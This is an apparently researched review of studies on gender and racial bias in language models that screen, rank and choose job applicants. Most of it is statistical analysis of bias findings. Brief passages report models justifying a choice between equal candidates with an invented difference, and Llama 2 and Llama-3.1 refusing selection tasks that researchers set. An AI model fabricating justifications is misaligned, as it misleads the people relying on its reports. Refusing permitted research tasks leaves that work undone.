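These differences are tiny on a 100-point scale, but GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five. If a résumé's score could move only in steps of five, an average difference of 0.45 would mean that about one résumé in eleven moved up a step when the applicant was a woman. Some of those steps would take an applicant past a hiring cut-off. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would qualify. Compared with similar white men, Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to qualify, white women 1.4 points more likely, and Black men 1.4 points less likely, which leaves a gap of 3.1 points between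 Black women and Black men.

An and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis on 500 random samples, each containing a fifth of the data, and when they replaced their brief instruction with a real job advertisement, with or without an equal-opportunity statement. Women's advantage was larger, and the penalty for Black men smaller, among applicants from California and New York than among those from Florida, Georgia and Texas. The researchers wonder whether the model is influenced by a state's politics, but they call this evidence only suggestive because the five states can differ in many other ways.

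The version published in 2025 added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers' summary in VoxDev, reports that all five models scored women higher whatever their race, and most scored Black men below white men. An and colleagues estimate that these differences in scores changed the chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points across the models.

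Another study found the same disadvantage for Black men but no advantage for women. As HR Dive reported, researchers tested AI tools on 550 real résumés, and the tools never favoured Black men's names over white men's. They favoured white names 85% of the time and women's names 11% of the time. The tools were three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for comparison instead of answering a question, although the University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) calls them large language models. Their results may not apply to a chatbot told to act as a hiring manager.

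Some differences between combined groups are much larger. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) used 400 first names from ten groups, each combining a gender with one of five ethnic backgrounds. For the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé, the Nemotron model gave a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. But this is a single example, and ten groups allow 45 comparisons for each condition, so it is a poor guide to the typical difference.

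In their gender test, Gao and colleagues presented every candidate under all four kinds of name, so they could have checked all thirteen models for intersectional effects. They published only the combined results, so a model with no significant racial gap in their table could still favour Black women and disadvantage Black men, as GPT-3.5 nearly did in An and colleagues' study.

### Real applications for teaching jobs

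Invented applicants are easy to produce in large numbers, but their résumés are simpler and more alike than real ones. For the preprint *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler and colleagues obtained real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district through a public records request. They kept the 801 applicants who had submitted both a résumé and recorded video answers to interview questions, and they transcribed the videos. Two-thirds of these applicants were women.

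The models received the job requirements, the résumé and the transcript. They had to summarize the applicant's qualifications, rate their experience, professionalism and fit, and give a hiring recommendation from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

The researchers first had GPT-3.5 rate the real applications. If an employer took only applicants rated 5, women would do better than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants would do better than white ones. If it also took applicants rated 4, white applicants would do better, and women and men would do about equally well. These estimates were too imprecise to support firm conclusions. Even precise estimates would not have proved bias, because the women who applied might have been stronger candidates.

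The researchers made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. They changed names, titles and pronouns throughout, including where applicants quoted pupils addressing them, and removed clues such as a mention of a husband. They also replaced each applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities, chosen at random, because a women's or historically Black college would have revealed the applicant's gender or race. When they asked the models to identify the applicants' gender and race, the answers usually matched the intended group more than 90% of the time, though some of the weaker models gave no usable answer.

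Across eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, women received higher ratings than men. Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants generally received higher ratings than white ones, with smaller differences in Mistral's models. The differences were at most about 0.2 standard deviations. An article in Knowledge at Wharton describes the same pattern in a later version of the study that covered 11 models.

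The researchers then varied the task using GPT-3.5. They reworded the instructions four times by translating them into another language and back, left out the interview transcripts, and dropped the request for a summary. The district was unusually diverse, and its name might have led the model to favour minority applicants, so they replaced it with the name of a mostly white district in West Virginia. The pattern persisted each time, so it is unlikely that one odd phrase produced the result, but all these variations used a single model and the same pool of teachers.

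### Did the bias really change direction?

The evidence that recent models lean towards women is fairly strong, because it comes from several studies with different applicants and instructions. In a Japanese setting, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) also found that all five models tested scored women higher, although the difference was not significant for Llama 3.3 70B. There is much weaker evidence that earlier models leaned towards men. In Gao and colleagues' audit, it comes from GPT-3.5-turbo alone, and GPT-3.5 favoured women in An and colleagues' résumé scores, Gaebler and colleagues' teaching applications, and the healthcare résumés that Wang and colleagues tested.

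OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, so these studies may not all have tested the same one. Version differences can't explain every disagreement, however, because *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two conflicting audits of the same June 2023 version. One found extensive gender and racial bias in résumé screening, while the other found neither, though it did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation.

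Gaebler and colleagues' study also included several other models from 2023, among them GPT-4, Claude 2 and Mistral 7B, and found higher ratings for women across the models. If models in general had favoured men in 2023 and switched the following year, the change should have appeared in that study. Gao and colleagues' data show that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men under their instruction and that later models given the same instruction did not. Establishing a change between whole generations would require testing more models from 2023 in the same way.

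It is also uncertain whether the lean towards women is now fading. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant difference by gender or race in five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Their yes-or-no hiring test could reliably detect racial gaps of about 0.5 points or more. Several of the racial gaps in Gao and colleagues' table are near or below that size, so the two audits conflict less than their main findings suggest.

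Vohra and Ravikiran also tested the effect of letting models reason before answering, which Gao and colleagues had not allowed. Without reasoning, two models rated Black applicants 0.075 points higher than white applicants on a five-point scale, and the difference fell to 0.009 points when reasoning was turned on. The uncertainty ranges overlap and the test covered only race, so this is only weak evidence that reasoning reduces bias.

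### More callbacks but lower pay

Even recent models can favour men when they judge applicants one at a time. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries, both as a regular recruiter and as a senior human-resources expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male version of a résumé got the higher average estimate, by 1% to 3%. As a recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated salaries $899 higher on average for the male versions, though the same model advanced women more often than men in Gao and colleagues' audit.

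Part of the salary gap came from the gendered descriptions in the résumés. When both versions had the same descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as a regular recruiter, but in only one of four acting as the senior expert.

Both leanings can also appear within one study. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models identical résumés under men's and women's names and asked about qualifications, hiring and pay. The models rated women as more qualified and were up to three times as likely to hire them, but recommended paying them less. Some models offered women around 89 cents for every dollar they offered men. An employer that tested only the hiring decision would conclude that such a model favours women and would miss the pay gap.

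### Next to human employers

GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap was almost exactly the same size as the 2.1-point gap Kline and colleagues found among employers, and in the same direction. Among the later models in Gao and colleagues' audit, only Llama-3.1-8B had a racial gap that large, and its gap favoured Black names.

Gaebler and colleagues report differences in standard deviations, so comparing them with callback rates requires a rough conversion. If ratings followed a bell curve and an employer interviewed the top half of applicants, an advantage of 0.1 standard deviations would produce a gap of about 4 percentage points. If the employer interviewed only the top fifth, the gap would be just under 3 points. The disparities the researchers call moderate could therefore match or exceed the racial gap in human employers' callbacks, but in the opposite direction.

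The models look more biased on gender than the average employer. Kline and colleagues found an average gender gap near zero among employers, and their result is consistent with a gap of at most about 0.6 points. Eight of the thirteen models in Gao and colleagues' study had a larger gap than that, although only four exceeded one point. The most direct comparison is with Claude 3 Haiku, which advanced about the same share of applicants as the employers contacted. Its gender gap was nearly three times the employers' racial gap.

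Most of the models were more even-handed than many individual companies, as opposed to the average across companies. Only Claude 3 Haiku's gender gap exceeded 2.7 points, the standard deviation of the gap across Kline and colleagues' companies. But some of those companies favored men and others favored women, so an applicant turned away by one might do better at the next. If many employers screened with the same model under similar instructions, an applicant would face the same bias at each of them.

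## What happens when a model must choose between a man and a woman?

Models choosing between a man and a woman with similar CVs usually favor the woman somewhat. In most tests, though, the order of the candidates in the prompt affects the choice more than their gender does. Rozado ran the broadest of these tests, with 22 models and 70 occupations.

### Rozado's six experiments

Rozado had 13 language models write 700 CVs and 700 job descriptions, ten of each per occupation. The CVs contained no names or other signs of gender. For each job description, Rozado drew two CVs from the same occupation, put a man's name on one and a woman's on the other, and asked each model which candidate was more suitable. The first names came from lists of 110 men's names and 110 women's names. Later experiments changed the gender cues or the question.

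| What the model saw | Result |
|---|---|
| A man's name and a woman's name | Woman chosen 56.9% of the time |
| The same, plus a line stating each candidate's gender | Woman chosen 58.9% |
| "Candidate A" for every man, "Candidate B" for every woman | Candidate A chosen 52.3% |
| The same labels, alternating between men and women | Men and women chosen equally often |
| One CV at a time, to rate from 1 to 10 | Negligible difference, favouring women |
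| Pronouns after one candidate's name but not the other's | Candidate with pronouns chosen 53.0% |

In the first experiment, the models favored women in every occupation, although the preference was not significant for carpenters. The preference tended to be larger in occupations that employ more women (a correlation of 0.48), so stereotypes about jobs seem to have changed its size without reversing it. Neither larger models nor models that reason at length before answering, such as o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were less biased.

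In the third experiment, the models slightly favored "Candidate A", the label Rozado first gave to all the men. They were responding to the label and had no way to know who was a man, so the result is easy to mistake for a slight bias for men. The difference vanished when Rozado alternated the labels. That parity was almost guaranteed because the CVs had no gender cues, so it confirms that the procedure works but is not further evidence about bias.

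Including pronouns helped male and female candidates alike, and the effect was significant in 17 of the 22 models. A detail irrelevant to the job can therefore shift a model's choices even when it doesn't favour either gender.

### Why the names change places

Rozado showed each pair of CVs twice, swapping the names the second time, because one CV may be better than the other. If the CVs stay in the same order, swapping the names also changes whether the man or the woman comes first.

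| The model always chooses | Sarah's name on the first CV | Scott's name on the first CV | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| the woman | Sarah | Sarah | 100% |
| the man | Scott | Scott | 0% |
| the second CV, for its content | Scott | Sarah | 50% |
| the first candidate, whoever it is | Sarah | Scott | 50% |

The swap stops a difference in quality, or a tendency to choose the first candidate, from looking like gender bias. But a model that always chooses the first candidate then chooses each gender 50% of the time, which is a perfect score for gender neutrality. That score doesn't show that the model would treat men and women equally if its choices depended on the candidates.

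No model in Rozado's study was that extreme on average, but position bias was strong. The models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 significantly favoured the first position, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking favoured the second. Women were chosen 56.9% of the time overall. Together, these figures imply that the woman won about 70% of the time when she came first but only 43% when she came second.

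### Can position bias hide a preference?

*AI-AI Bias* (2024), a study of whether models prefer text written by other models, shows with an example how position bias can shrink a measured preference. Suppose a model picks the first item regardless of its content in 80% of cases, and picks its preferred kind of item in 90% of the rest. If each pair is shown in both orders, the content-blind picks split evenly between the two kinds of item, so the measured preference is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%.

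Whether 58% or 90% better describes this model depends on why it chooses by position. *Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that models do this when they are indifferent and the prompt doesn't let them declare a tie. In its experiments, averaging over both orders turned such choices into a 50–50 split and gave better predictions of the models' other choices. If that explains this model's behavior, it has no preference in most cases, and 58% is the fairer figure.

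*Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) shows that position can also override a preference. In its example, a model values option A at 5.0 and option B at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature zero it always chooses the first option, so it appears indifferent between them. Adding random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction to the first option's value reveals the preference for B. The model then chooses A 62.5% of the time when A comes first, and B 87.5% of the time when B comes first.

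They looked for this pattern by asking three models to choose between paint colours for a child's room. At temperature zero, the models chose by position at least 98% of the time in all twelve combinations of model and colour quality. At temperature one, where answers vary more, eight of the twelve showed a significant preference for one colour. A model that chooses by position may therefore still have a real preference, which swapping the order at temperature zero can miss.

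The same study compared men and women using résumés for four occupations. At temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman 54.8% of the time, and Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B showed similar preferences. But position had a much larger effect than gender, with GPT-4o-mini choosing the candidate in its favoured position 92.8% of the time. These two figures imply that the woman was chosen despite being in the unfavoured position in about 6.0% of comparisons, and the man in about 1.2%.

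Yin and colleagues found that models tended to choose the first of two strong résumés but the second of two weak ones. This may help explain why most of the models Rozado tested favoured the first candidate, since they gave the CVs in that study an average rating above 8.6 out of 10.

Individual names also affected the choice. Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 64% of 128 trials, although both names suggest white American men. Yin and colleagues used only four men's and four women's names in their gender comparison, so some of the apparent gender effect could come from particular names. Rozado's CV study used much longer lists of names, so this is less likely there.

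### Choosing and rating

When the models in Rozado's study rated the same CVs separately, women averaged only 0.04 points more than men on the ten-point scale. The gap is small partly because ratings allow ties. A model that slightly favors the woman's CV may still give both CVs an 8, but it can't tie them when it must choose one.

This probably isn't the whole explanation. If a model simply chose the CV it would have rated higher, and its ratings followed a bell curve, then with the reported effect size of 0.09 it would choose the woman about 53% of the time. The actual figure was 56.9%, even though position bias diluted the preference. Coarse ratings may hide part of the preference, or gender may matter more when the model sees a man and a woman together. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

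Rozado also reports that no individual model had a significant gap in its ratings after correction for multiple tests. This conflicts with the pooled test, which gave a t-score (similar to a z-score) of 16.14. For 22 models to produce a pooled score that high, at least one must score about 3.4 or more (16.14 ÷ √22) on its own. That score has a p-value of roughly 0.0006, well below the strictest limit in the correction, 0.0023. Unless the individual tests used different data, at least one model must have rated women significantly higher.

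Other studies have found clearer gaps when models rate candidates separately. In the Japanese experiment *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, women scored 0.16 points higher than men on average, with an effect size of 0.22 across the five models and 0.38 for GPT-4o. Effect sizes from different designs are only roughly comparable, but these are well above Rozado's 0.09. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, models were 14% more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men, a much larger gap than in their ratings of qualifications. Separate judgments can also favor men, as when the models Keita and colleagues tested estimated higher salaries for them.

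### When one candidate is better

A forced choice between nearly equal candidates shows how a model breaks a tie, but many hiring decisions aren't close. Suppose a model scores candidates out of 100, adds one point for women, and compares a man and a woman picked at random from a pool whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The extra point would decide every choice between identical CVs, but it would change the winner in only about 3% of these random comparisons.

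Rozado acknowledges that the CVs in the study were unusually similar, but argues that employers often choose between similar candidates in the final stages of hiring, when only a few strong ones remain. This is a good reason to take the result seriously for finalists, but it doesn't justify applying the 56.9% figure to a first screening of hundreds of very different applicants.

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on pairs of equally and unequally qualified candidates. They built résumés from 186 job descriptions and, in the unequal pairs, gave one candidate up to three more relevant qualifications than the other. The models could abstain. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate 98% to 99% of the time when the difference was three qualifications, and 83% to 93% of the time when it was one. Most of the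 errors were abstentions, and the models overrated weaker candidates at similar rates across race and gender. The models seldom seem to have chosen a clearly less qualified candidate because of gender.

With equal candidates and no option to abstain, several models favoured women and Black candidates, while GPT-5 showed negligible differences. When models could abstain, many of the preferences nearly disappeared. These are the results for software engineering jobs:

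| Model | Chose the man | Chose the woman | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 27% | 42% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15% | 25% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9% | 19% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 4% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Models chose women more often than men in 17 of the 27 combinations of nine models and three occupations, and men more often in two. The other eight were tied. The preference for women persisted, but it was often tiny. For wind turbine technicians, GPT-5 abstained only 66% of the time and split its remaining choices evenly between men and women.

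Abstaining isn't always a sign of good judgment. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on at least 98% of pairs of equally qualified candidates, but when one candidate had an extra qualification, it chose the better candidate no more than half the time. Castleman and colleagues also found that models sometimes acknowledged that two candidates were equal and then justified a choice with an invented difference, such as better formatting.

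### Choosing from a job advertisement alone

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, found far larger differences between models. Using 332,044 advertisements from an Indian government job portal, they asked six small open models whether to interview "Mr. X" or "Ms. X". The prompt included no CVs and described the two candidates as equally qualified. According to the paper's abstract, most models favoured men, but in the results by model, three favoured men and three favoured women.

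The researchers also reversed the order of "Mr." and "Ms." in the prompt. The last column below averages the two orders.

| Model | Women's share, original order | Women's share, reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 1.4% | 99.9% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1 | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41% |
| Granite | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70% |
| Llama-3 | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93% |

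Ministral's choices depended almost entirely on position, so it appears to be the model most biased against women in one order and most biased for them in the other. After averaging the two orders, only Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 still favour men. The range from 1.4% to 87.3% is therefore a poor measure of how much the models differ on gender.

Because the test includes no CVs, it measures which gender a model associates with a job more than how the model would screen real applicants. Llama-3.1 recommended the woman for 31% of construction and extraction jobs and 50% of personal care and service jobs. Across broad occupational groups, its rate of recommending the woman correlated strongly (0.84) with how often Indian employers had explicitly asked for women. When an advertisement stated a preference for one gender, the model usually recommended that gender.

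These associations can affect pay even when a model recommends men and women equally often. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted each model's cut-off so that it recommended women for half the jobs, then compared the advertised wages. With Granite and Llama-3.1, jobs where the model recommended women paid about 9% less than jobs where it recommended men. With Ministral they paid 57% less, and with Llama-3 about 16% more. Only 36% of the advertisements gave a salary range, so these figures may not hold for the rest.

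The result also depended heavily on the role the prompt gave the model. Llama-3.1 recommended the woman 95% of the time in the role of a person very open to new experiences, and 11% in the role of a disagreeable person. In the disagreeable role, it also refused to choose in 64% of cases, often with the explanation that choosing by gender would be discriminatory.

### Promotions and layoffs

A model might choose women more often than men because it rates them more favourably, or because it tends to name the woman whatever the question. Decisions that harm the chosen person, such as layoffs, help to separate these explanations. A model that rated women more favourably would choose them for layoffs less often than men, while one that tended to name the woman would still choose them more often.

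Rozado (2026) tested 20 models on 24 scenarios in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank. The chosen person gained something in twelve of the scenarios, such as a promotion, a loan or a university place, and lost something in the other twelve, for example through a layoff or an eviction. Each model again saw every pair of documents twice, with the genders swapped the second time.

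For favourable outcomes, the models chose the woman 56.4% of the time, or 54.1% when the prompt gave names but didn't state gender. The preference was significant in ten of the twelve scenarios. The two exceptions were medical decisions about who should receive an organ transplant and who should be treated first. The report's z-scores match the correct one-sample test, so they aren't inflated like those in the CV study.

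For unfavourable outcomes, the models chose the woman 48.7% of the time. The only scenario with a significant difference was a relationship dispute, in which the models blamed the man more often. The models would have chosen the woman for about 44% of unfavourable outcomes if they had judged women more favourably by the same amount in every decision, and for about 56% if they had only tended to name the woman. The two tendencies might have partly cancelled out, or the models might use gender mainly when awarding something desirable.

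The effect of candidate order also depended on the type of decision. The models chose the first candidate for 57.2% of favourable outcomes, but Rozado found little or no order effect for unfavourable ones. An employer that tested a model only on promotions could therefore misjudge how it would choose people for redundancy.

### Older and newer models

Most of this evidence comes from models that their developers have since replaced. Rozado posted the preprint of the CV study in May 2025, so its 22 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are at least a year and a half old. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi tested small models from 2024, and the Manhattan Institute report includes slightly newer models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

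The newest models in these side-by-side tests are GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, both released in August 2025 and tested by Castleman and colleagues. GPT-5 chose men and women about equally often, which is consistent with the small gaps Gao and colleagues found when OpenAI's later GPT-5.4-mini judged applicants one at a time. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, also newer than GPT-5, still scored women higher when it rated applicants separately in the Japanese experiment, with an effect size of 0.34. At least one newer model therefore still favors women, and its preference might be larger than those scores suggest if it had to choose between a man and a woman.

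## What happens when a model picks a shortlist, team or committee?

When a model picks several people from one pool, it can consider the make-up of the group, for instance by always choosing a mix of women and men. A few results suggest that models do something like this, but most studies report only average selection rates, which can't show whether each group was mixed.

### Four places, six women and six men

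Suppose a model has to choose a committee of four from six women and six men with equally good applications. There are 495 possible committees, and if gender plays no part, each is equally likely.

| Women on the committee | Possible committees | Share of all committees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 120 | 24.2% |
| 2 | 225 | 45.5% |
| 3 | 120 | 24.2% |
| 4 | 15 | 3.0% |

(The 225 comes from 15 ways of choosing two women from six, times 15 ways of choosing two men.)

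A single committee of four women is weak evidence of bias, because chance produces a committee of only one gender 6% of the time. A handful of choices isn't much better. In *What Does a Software Engineer Look Like?* (2025), GPT-4 chose a man as the best candidate for three of four software roles. If each choice were a coin toss between a man and a woman, at least three of the four would be men 31% of the time.

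Suppose the model picks 50 committees, and every one has two women and two men. Women fill half the places, which is the expected average, so a test that compares their share of places with their share of the pool finds no difference. But the probability of getting 50 even splits in a row by chance is about 8 in 10¹⁸, so the model must be using gender.

To detect this, researchers have to look at how much the number of women varies between committees, as well as at the average. Chance would produce about 23 even splits in 50 committees, and 31 or more would be significant at the 5% level. Researchers also need to randomly reassign the names to the applications before each selection. A model that sees the same twelve people 50 times at temperature zero should return the same committee 50 times, which amounts to one observation. With random assignment, the figures in the table hold even when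 some applications are stronger than others, because a model that ignores names will keep picking the strongest four, and chance will determine how many of those four have women's names.

In this evenly split pool, a habit of balancing disadvantages neither gender on average, but it does disadvantage some individuals. A choice made without regard to gender would be uneven in 270 of the 495 cases, and in those cases a model that always picks two women and two men has to pass over one or two people it would otherwise have picked. In a pool of three women and nine men, the same habit gives women a large advantage, with a 67% chance of a place for each woman and a 22% chance for each man.

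### Choosing professors for a hiring committee

In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) asked six models and 100 American crowdworkers to choose three of ten academics for a hiring committee. Two of the ten were women, and five were people of colour. The prompt listed only each person's name, gender and race. Each model did the task 100 times.

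Random choice would put 0.6 women on the average committee and leave 47% of committees with no women. Llama 2 refused the task because it involved race and gender. The other models chose about one woman on average, which gave each woman a 50% chance of selection and each man a 25% chance. They also chose about two people of colour on average, compared with the 1.5 expected by chance.

The crowdworkers made similar choices. They picked 0.90 women on average with a standard deviation of 0.46, which works out at about 78 people choosing exactly one woman, 16 choosing none and 6 choosing both. By chance, only about 47 would have chosen exactly one, so many of them were probably aiming for a mixed committee. (All six models still differed significantly from the crowdworkers after correction for multiple tests, though in Llama 2's case the refusals may be the reason.)

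This is weak evidence that the models were aiming for the same thing. The models knew only the candidates' names, gender and race, and one of the two women, Alice, was first on the list. A model with a position bias towards the first name would have put a woman on the committee regardless of how it weighed gender.

The same study included a scholarship task in which respondents chose four students from a pool of ten, five white and five of colour, all with the same top score on a college admissions test. Five of the models averaged two students of colour, exactly the pool's share. That average doesn't show how a model chose, because a model could reach it by ignoring race, by always aiming for two white students and two of colour, or by copying out the first four names, two of which belonged to white students. The crowdworkers and Llama 2 leaned clearly towards students of colour, with an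 average of nearly three.

When Arunasalam and colleagues gave the white students higher scores, every model except Llama 2 stopped choosing students of colour. Any preference the other models had for a mixed group was too weak to override the difference in scores.

### Software teams and the they/them gap

Real candidates differ in more than gender and race. In *Once Upon a Team*, Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 developer profiles from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They sorted the profiles into 100 groups of ten, with two people from each of five countries. They then asked three models to pick a team of six from each group and give each member a task. Each model did this ten times per group, which produced 3,000 teams in total.

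The developers were real people with their own biographies, so the researchers had no matched pairs to compare. They instead used logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant, and adjusted for factors such as years of experience, biography length and the technologies mentioned. The results are odds ratios. A ratio below 1 means lower odds of selection than for a developer who uses he/him pronouns or, in the country rows, a developer from the United States.

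| | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek Chat | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| they/them | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| she/her | 0.79 | 1.10 (n.s.) | 1.05 (n.s.) |
| Nigeria | 1.46 | 1.54 | 1.39 |
| Brazil | 1.02 (n.s.) | 1.54 | 1.43 |
| India | 1.06 (n.s.) | 1.52 | 1.05 (n.s.) |

Six of every ten candidates got a place, so a typical developer had a 60% chance. From that baseline, an odds ratio of 0.79 lowers the chance to 54%, 0.17 lowers it to 20%, and 0.03 lowers it to about 4%. Nigeria's odds ratio of 1.46 raises it to 69%.

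These figures don't match the paper's introduction, where Parziale and colleagues write that Nigerian candidates and those using she/her were less likely to be selected, and that British candidates were consistently favoured. In their results, all three models favoured Nigerians over Americans, only GPT-4o-mini disadvantaged candidates using she/her, and British candidates did worse than Nigerians and Brazilians with every model.

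Most of the effects are also less certain than they look. The analysis treats each model's 10,000 individual decisions as independent, but every profile appears ten times. If a model picked the same team in all ten repetitions, there would be only 1,000 independent decisions, and the standard errors would be about three times as large. The interval for she/her with GPT-4o-mini would then run from 0.57 to 1.09, which is consistent with no effect, and none of the differences between countries in the table would be significant. This is the worst case, since the repetitions probably varied somewhat.

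The disadvantage for they/them would survive even that correction, in all three models. It is by far the largest effect of gender in the study, and a test that compared only men with women would have missed it. But it isn't yet proof that the pronouns caused the rejections. Developers who list they/them may write different biographies in ways that the regression doesn't capture, and a matched-pair test would rule that out. (For the rarest pronouns the method breaks down. Claude's odds ratio for "any/all" is above 72,000, with an interval from zero to infinity.)

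The models also assigned tasks differently by gender. All three were less likely to assign organizational or requirements work, rather than coding, to she/her users than to he/him users. DeepSeek was also less likely to give she/her users clerical or supportive tasks. This is the opposite of the stereotype that men write the code and women do the supporting work, although fewer organizational tasks could mean less say in how a project runs.

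*Algorithmic Bias as a Situated Practice*, a conference paper from August 2026, reports a much larger gap between men and women. Models selected and ranked candidates for 385,395 Chinese job advertisements, and women had 35% lower odds of selection than comparable men. If a man had a 50% chance of selection, a comparable woman would have a 39% chance. High grades and a degree from an elite university helped women less than men, and the penalty on high-achieving women grew when the prompt simulated time pressure.

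### Who else is in the pool

Adding a candidate who is worse than one of the finalists can change which finalist a model picks. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the attraction effect, a human bias in which a clearly inferior option makes the option it resembles look better. Both models showed the effect, and irrelevant details such as the extra candidate's gender made it stronger. An applicant could exploit this by submitting a second, worse CV under another name.

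The share of women in the pool may matter too. The most careful test of this used academic references rather than job applicants. In *Who Gets Cited?*, Jiangen He (2026) gave four models the title and abstract of a research paper with a list of 20 to 48 possible references, and usually asked them to pick the ten most relevant. Each reference had invented authors, who were either all men or all women.

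Some references are more relevant than others, so each one appeared with both men's and women's names. For a pool of 20 with five references by women, the model saw four versions of the list. Each reference kept its position and had women's names in one version and men's names in the other three. Dividing the number of times men's or women's names were selected by the number of times they appeared gives a fair comparison on the same set of papers.

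No model showed a significant difference in pools with equal numbers of men's and women's papers, but differences appeared in uneven pools. The table shows how much more often the models chose one gender's papers, calculated from the study's overall averages.

| Model | Mostly men in the pool | Mostly women in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | men's papers, 6% more often | men's papers, 4% more often |
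| GPT-4o-mini | men's papers, 2% more often | men's papers, 2% more often |
| Claude Haiku | men's papers, 3% more often | women's papers, 6% more often |
| Claude Sonnet | men's papers, 4% more often | women's papers, 4% more often |

GPT-4o favoured men whichever gender was in the majority, while the two Claude models favoured the majority gender. Most of GPT-4o-mini's differences were not significant. These differences are relative, so the absolute differences are small. If a model chose a third of the references, a 6% difference would be about two percentage points. The bias tended to grow with the size of the pool. It shrank slightly, but not significantly, when the models could choose more references.

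Favouring the majority is the opposite of balancing. If a model did the same with job applicants, and few of them were women, the shortlist would have a slightly smaller share of women than the applicant pool. An audit using equal numbers of men and women would not detect this. The effect may not carry over from reference lists to hiring or committees, though. A reference list has no obvious need for a mix of men and women, but people often want one on a committee, and the models may have learned that difference.

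GPT-4o's results are puzzling, because a steady preference for men ought to show up in even pools too. Perhaps GPT-4o leans towards men but picks five men and five women when the pool is even. Or there may be a difference in even pools that is too small for the test to detect. The study reports average selection rates for the even pools but not how often the lists split evenly, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

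### Scoring first and picking afterwards

An employer can also use a model to score each applicant separately, then shortlist those with the highest scores. A model used this way can't balance the group, because it scores each applicant without information about the others.

The best-known test of this kind is Wilson and Caliskan's 2024 paper *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, which tested the three embedding models behind the widely quoted figures of 85% for white names and 11% for women's names. They put 80 names on each of 554 résumés, measured how closely each version matched a job description, and selected the top 10%. For each model and each of nine occupations, they used a significance test to check whether men's and women's names, or Black and white names, were equally represented among those selected.

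There were 27 tests for gender, one for each combination of three models and nine occupations. The models significantly favoured men's names in 14 tests (51.9%), women's names in three (11.1%), and neither in ten (37%). These percentages are shares of tests, not shares of the places that men or women got, and they don't measure how large the gaps were.

The 85% is also a share of tests, but the number of tests is less clear. Wilson and Caliskan give 27 for race as well, and 23 of 27 would be 85%. However, they also report that Black names were favoured in 8.6% of tests, and no whole number out of 27 gives that percentage. All the race figures would fit 81 tests, with 69 favouring white names, seven favouring Black names and five favouring neither. There would be 81 tests if the researchers had repeated each of the 27 at three different cut-offs, though they don't describe doing so.

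*Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, a Brookings Institution article by Wilson and Caliskan (2025), says that Black men's names were selected 0% of the time compared with white men's. In their study, white men's names were significantly favoured in all 27 tests, but Black men's names could still have been among those selected every time. The article's wording makes it easy to conclude, mistakenly, that Black men's names were never selected.

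The racial result also depended on the choice of names. In the main experiment, the white names were about 5.5 times as common as the Black men's names in a large collection of text, to reflect the difference in population. When the researchers used equally common names, the result reversed, and the models favoured Black names in 14 of 27 tests and white names in six. The models may have been responding partly to how familiar a name was. This possibility weakens the conclusion that they preferred white applicants because of their race, though a real applicant with an uncommon name could still be at a disadvantage.

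Newer chat models produce gaps between groups in shortlisting even when résumés have no names. For *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues wrote one résumé for each of 100 jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. These details suggested a man or woman of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian background. Eighteen models scored every version on a scale of 1 to 100, and the researchers recorded which groups reached the top score for each job.

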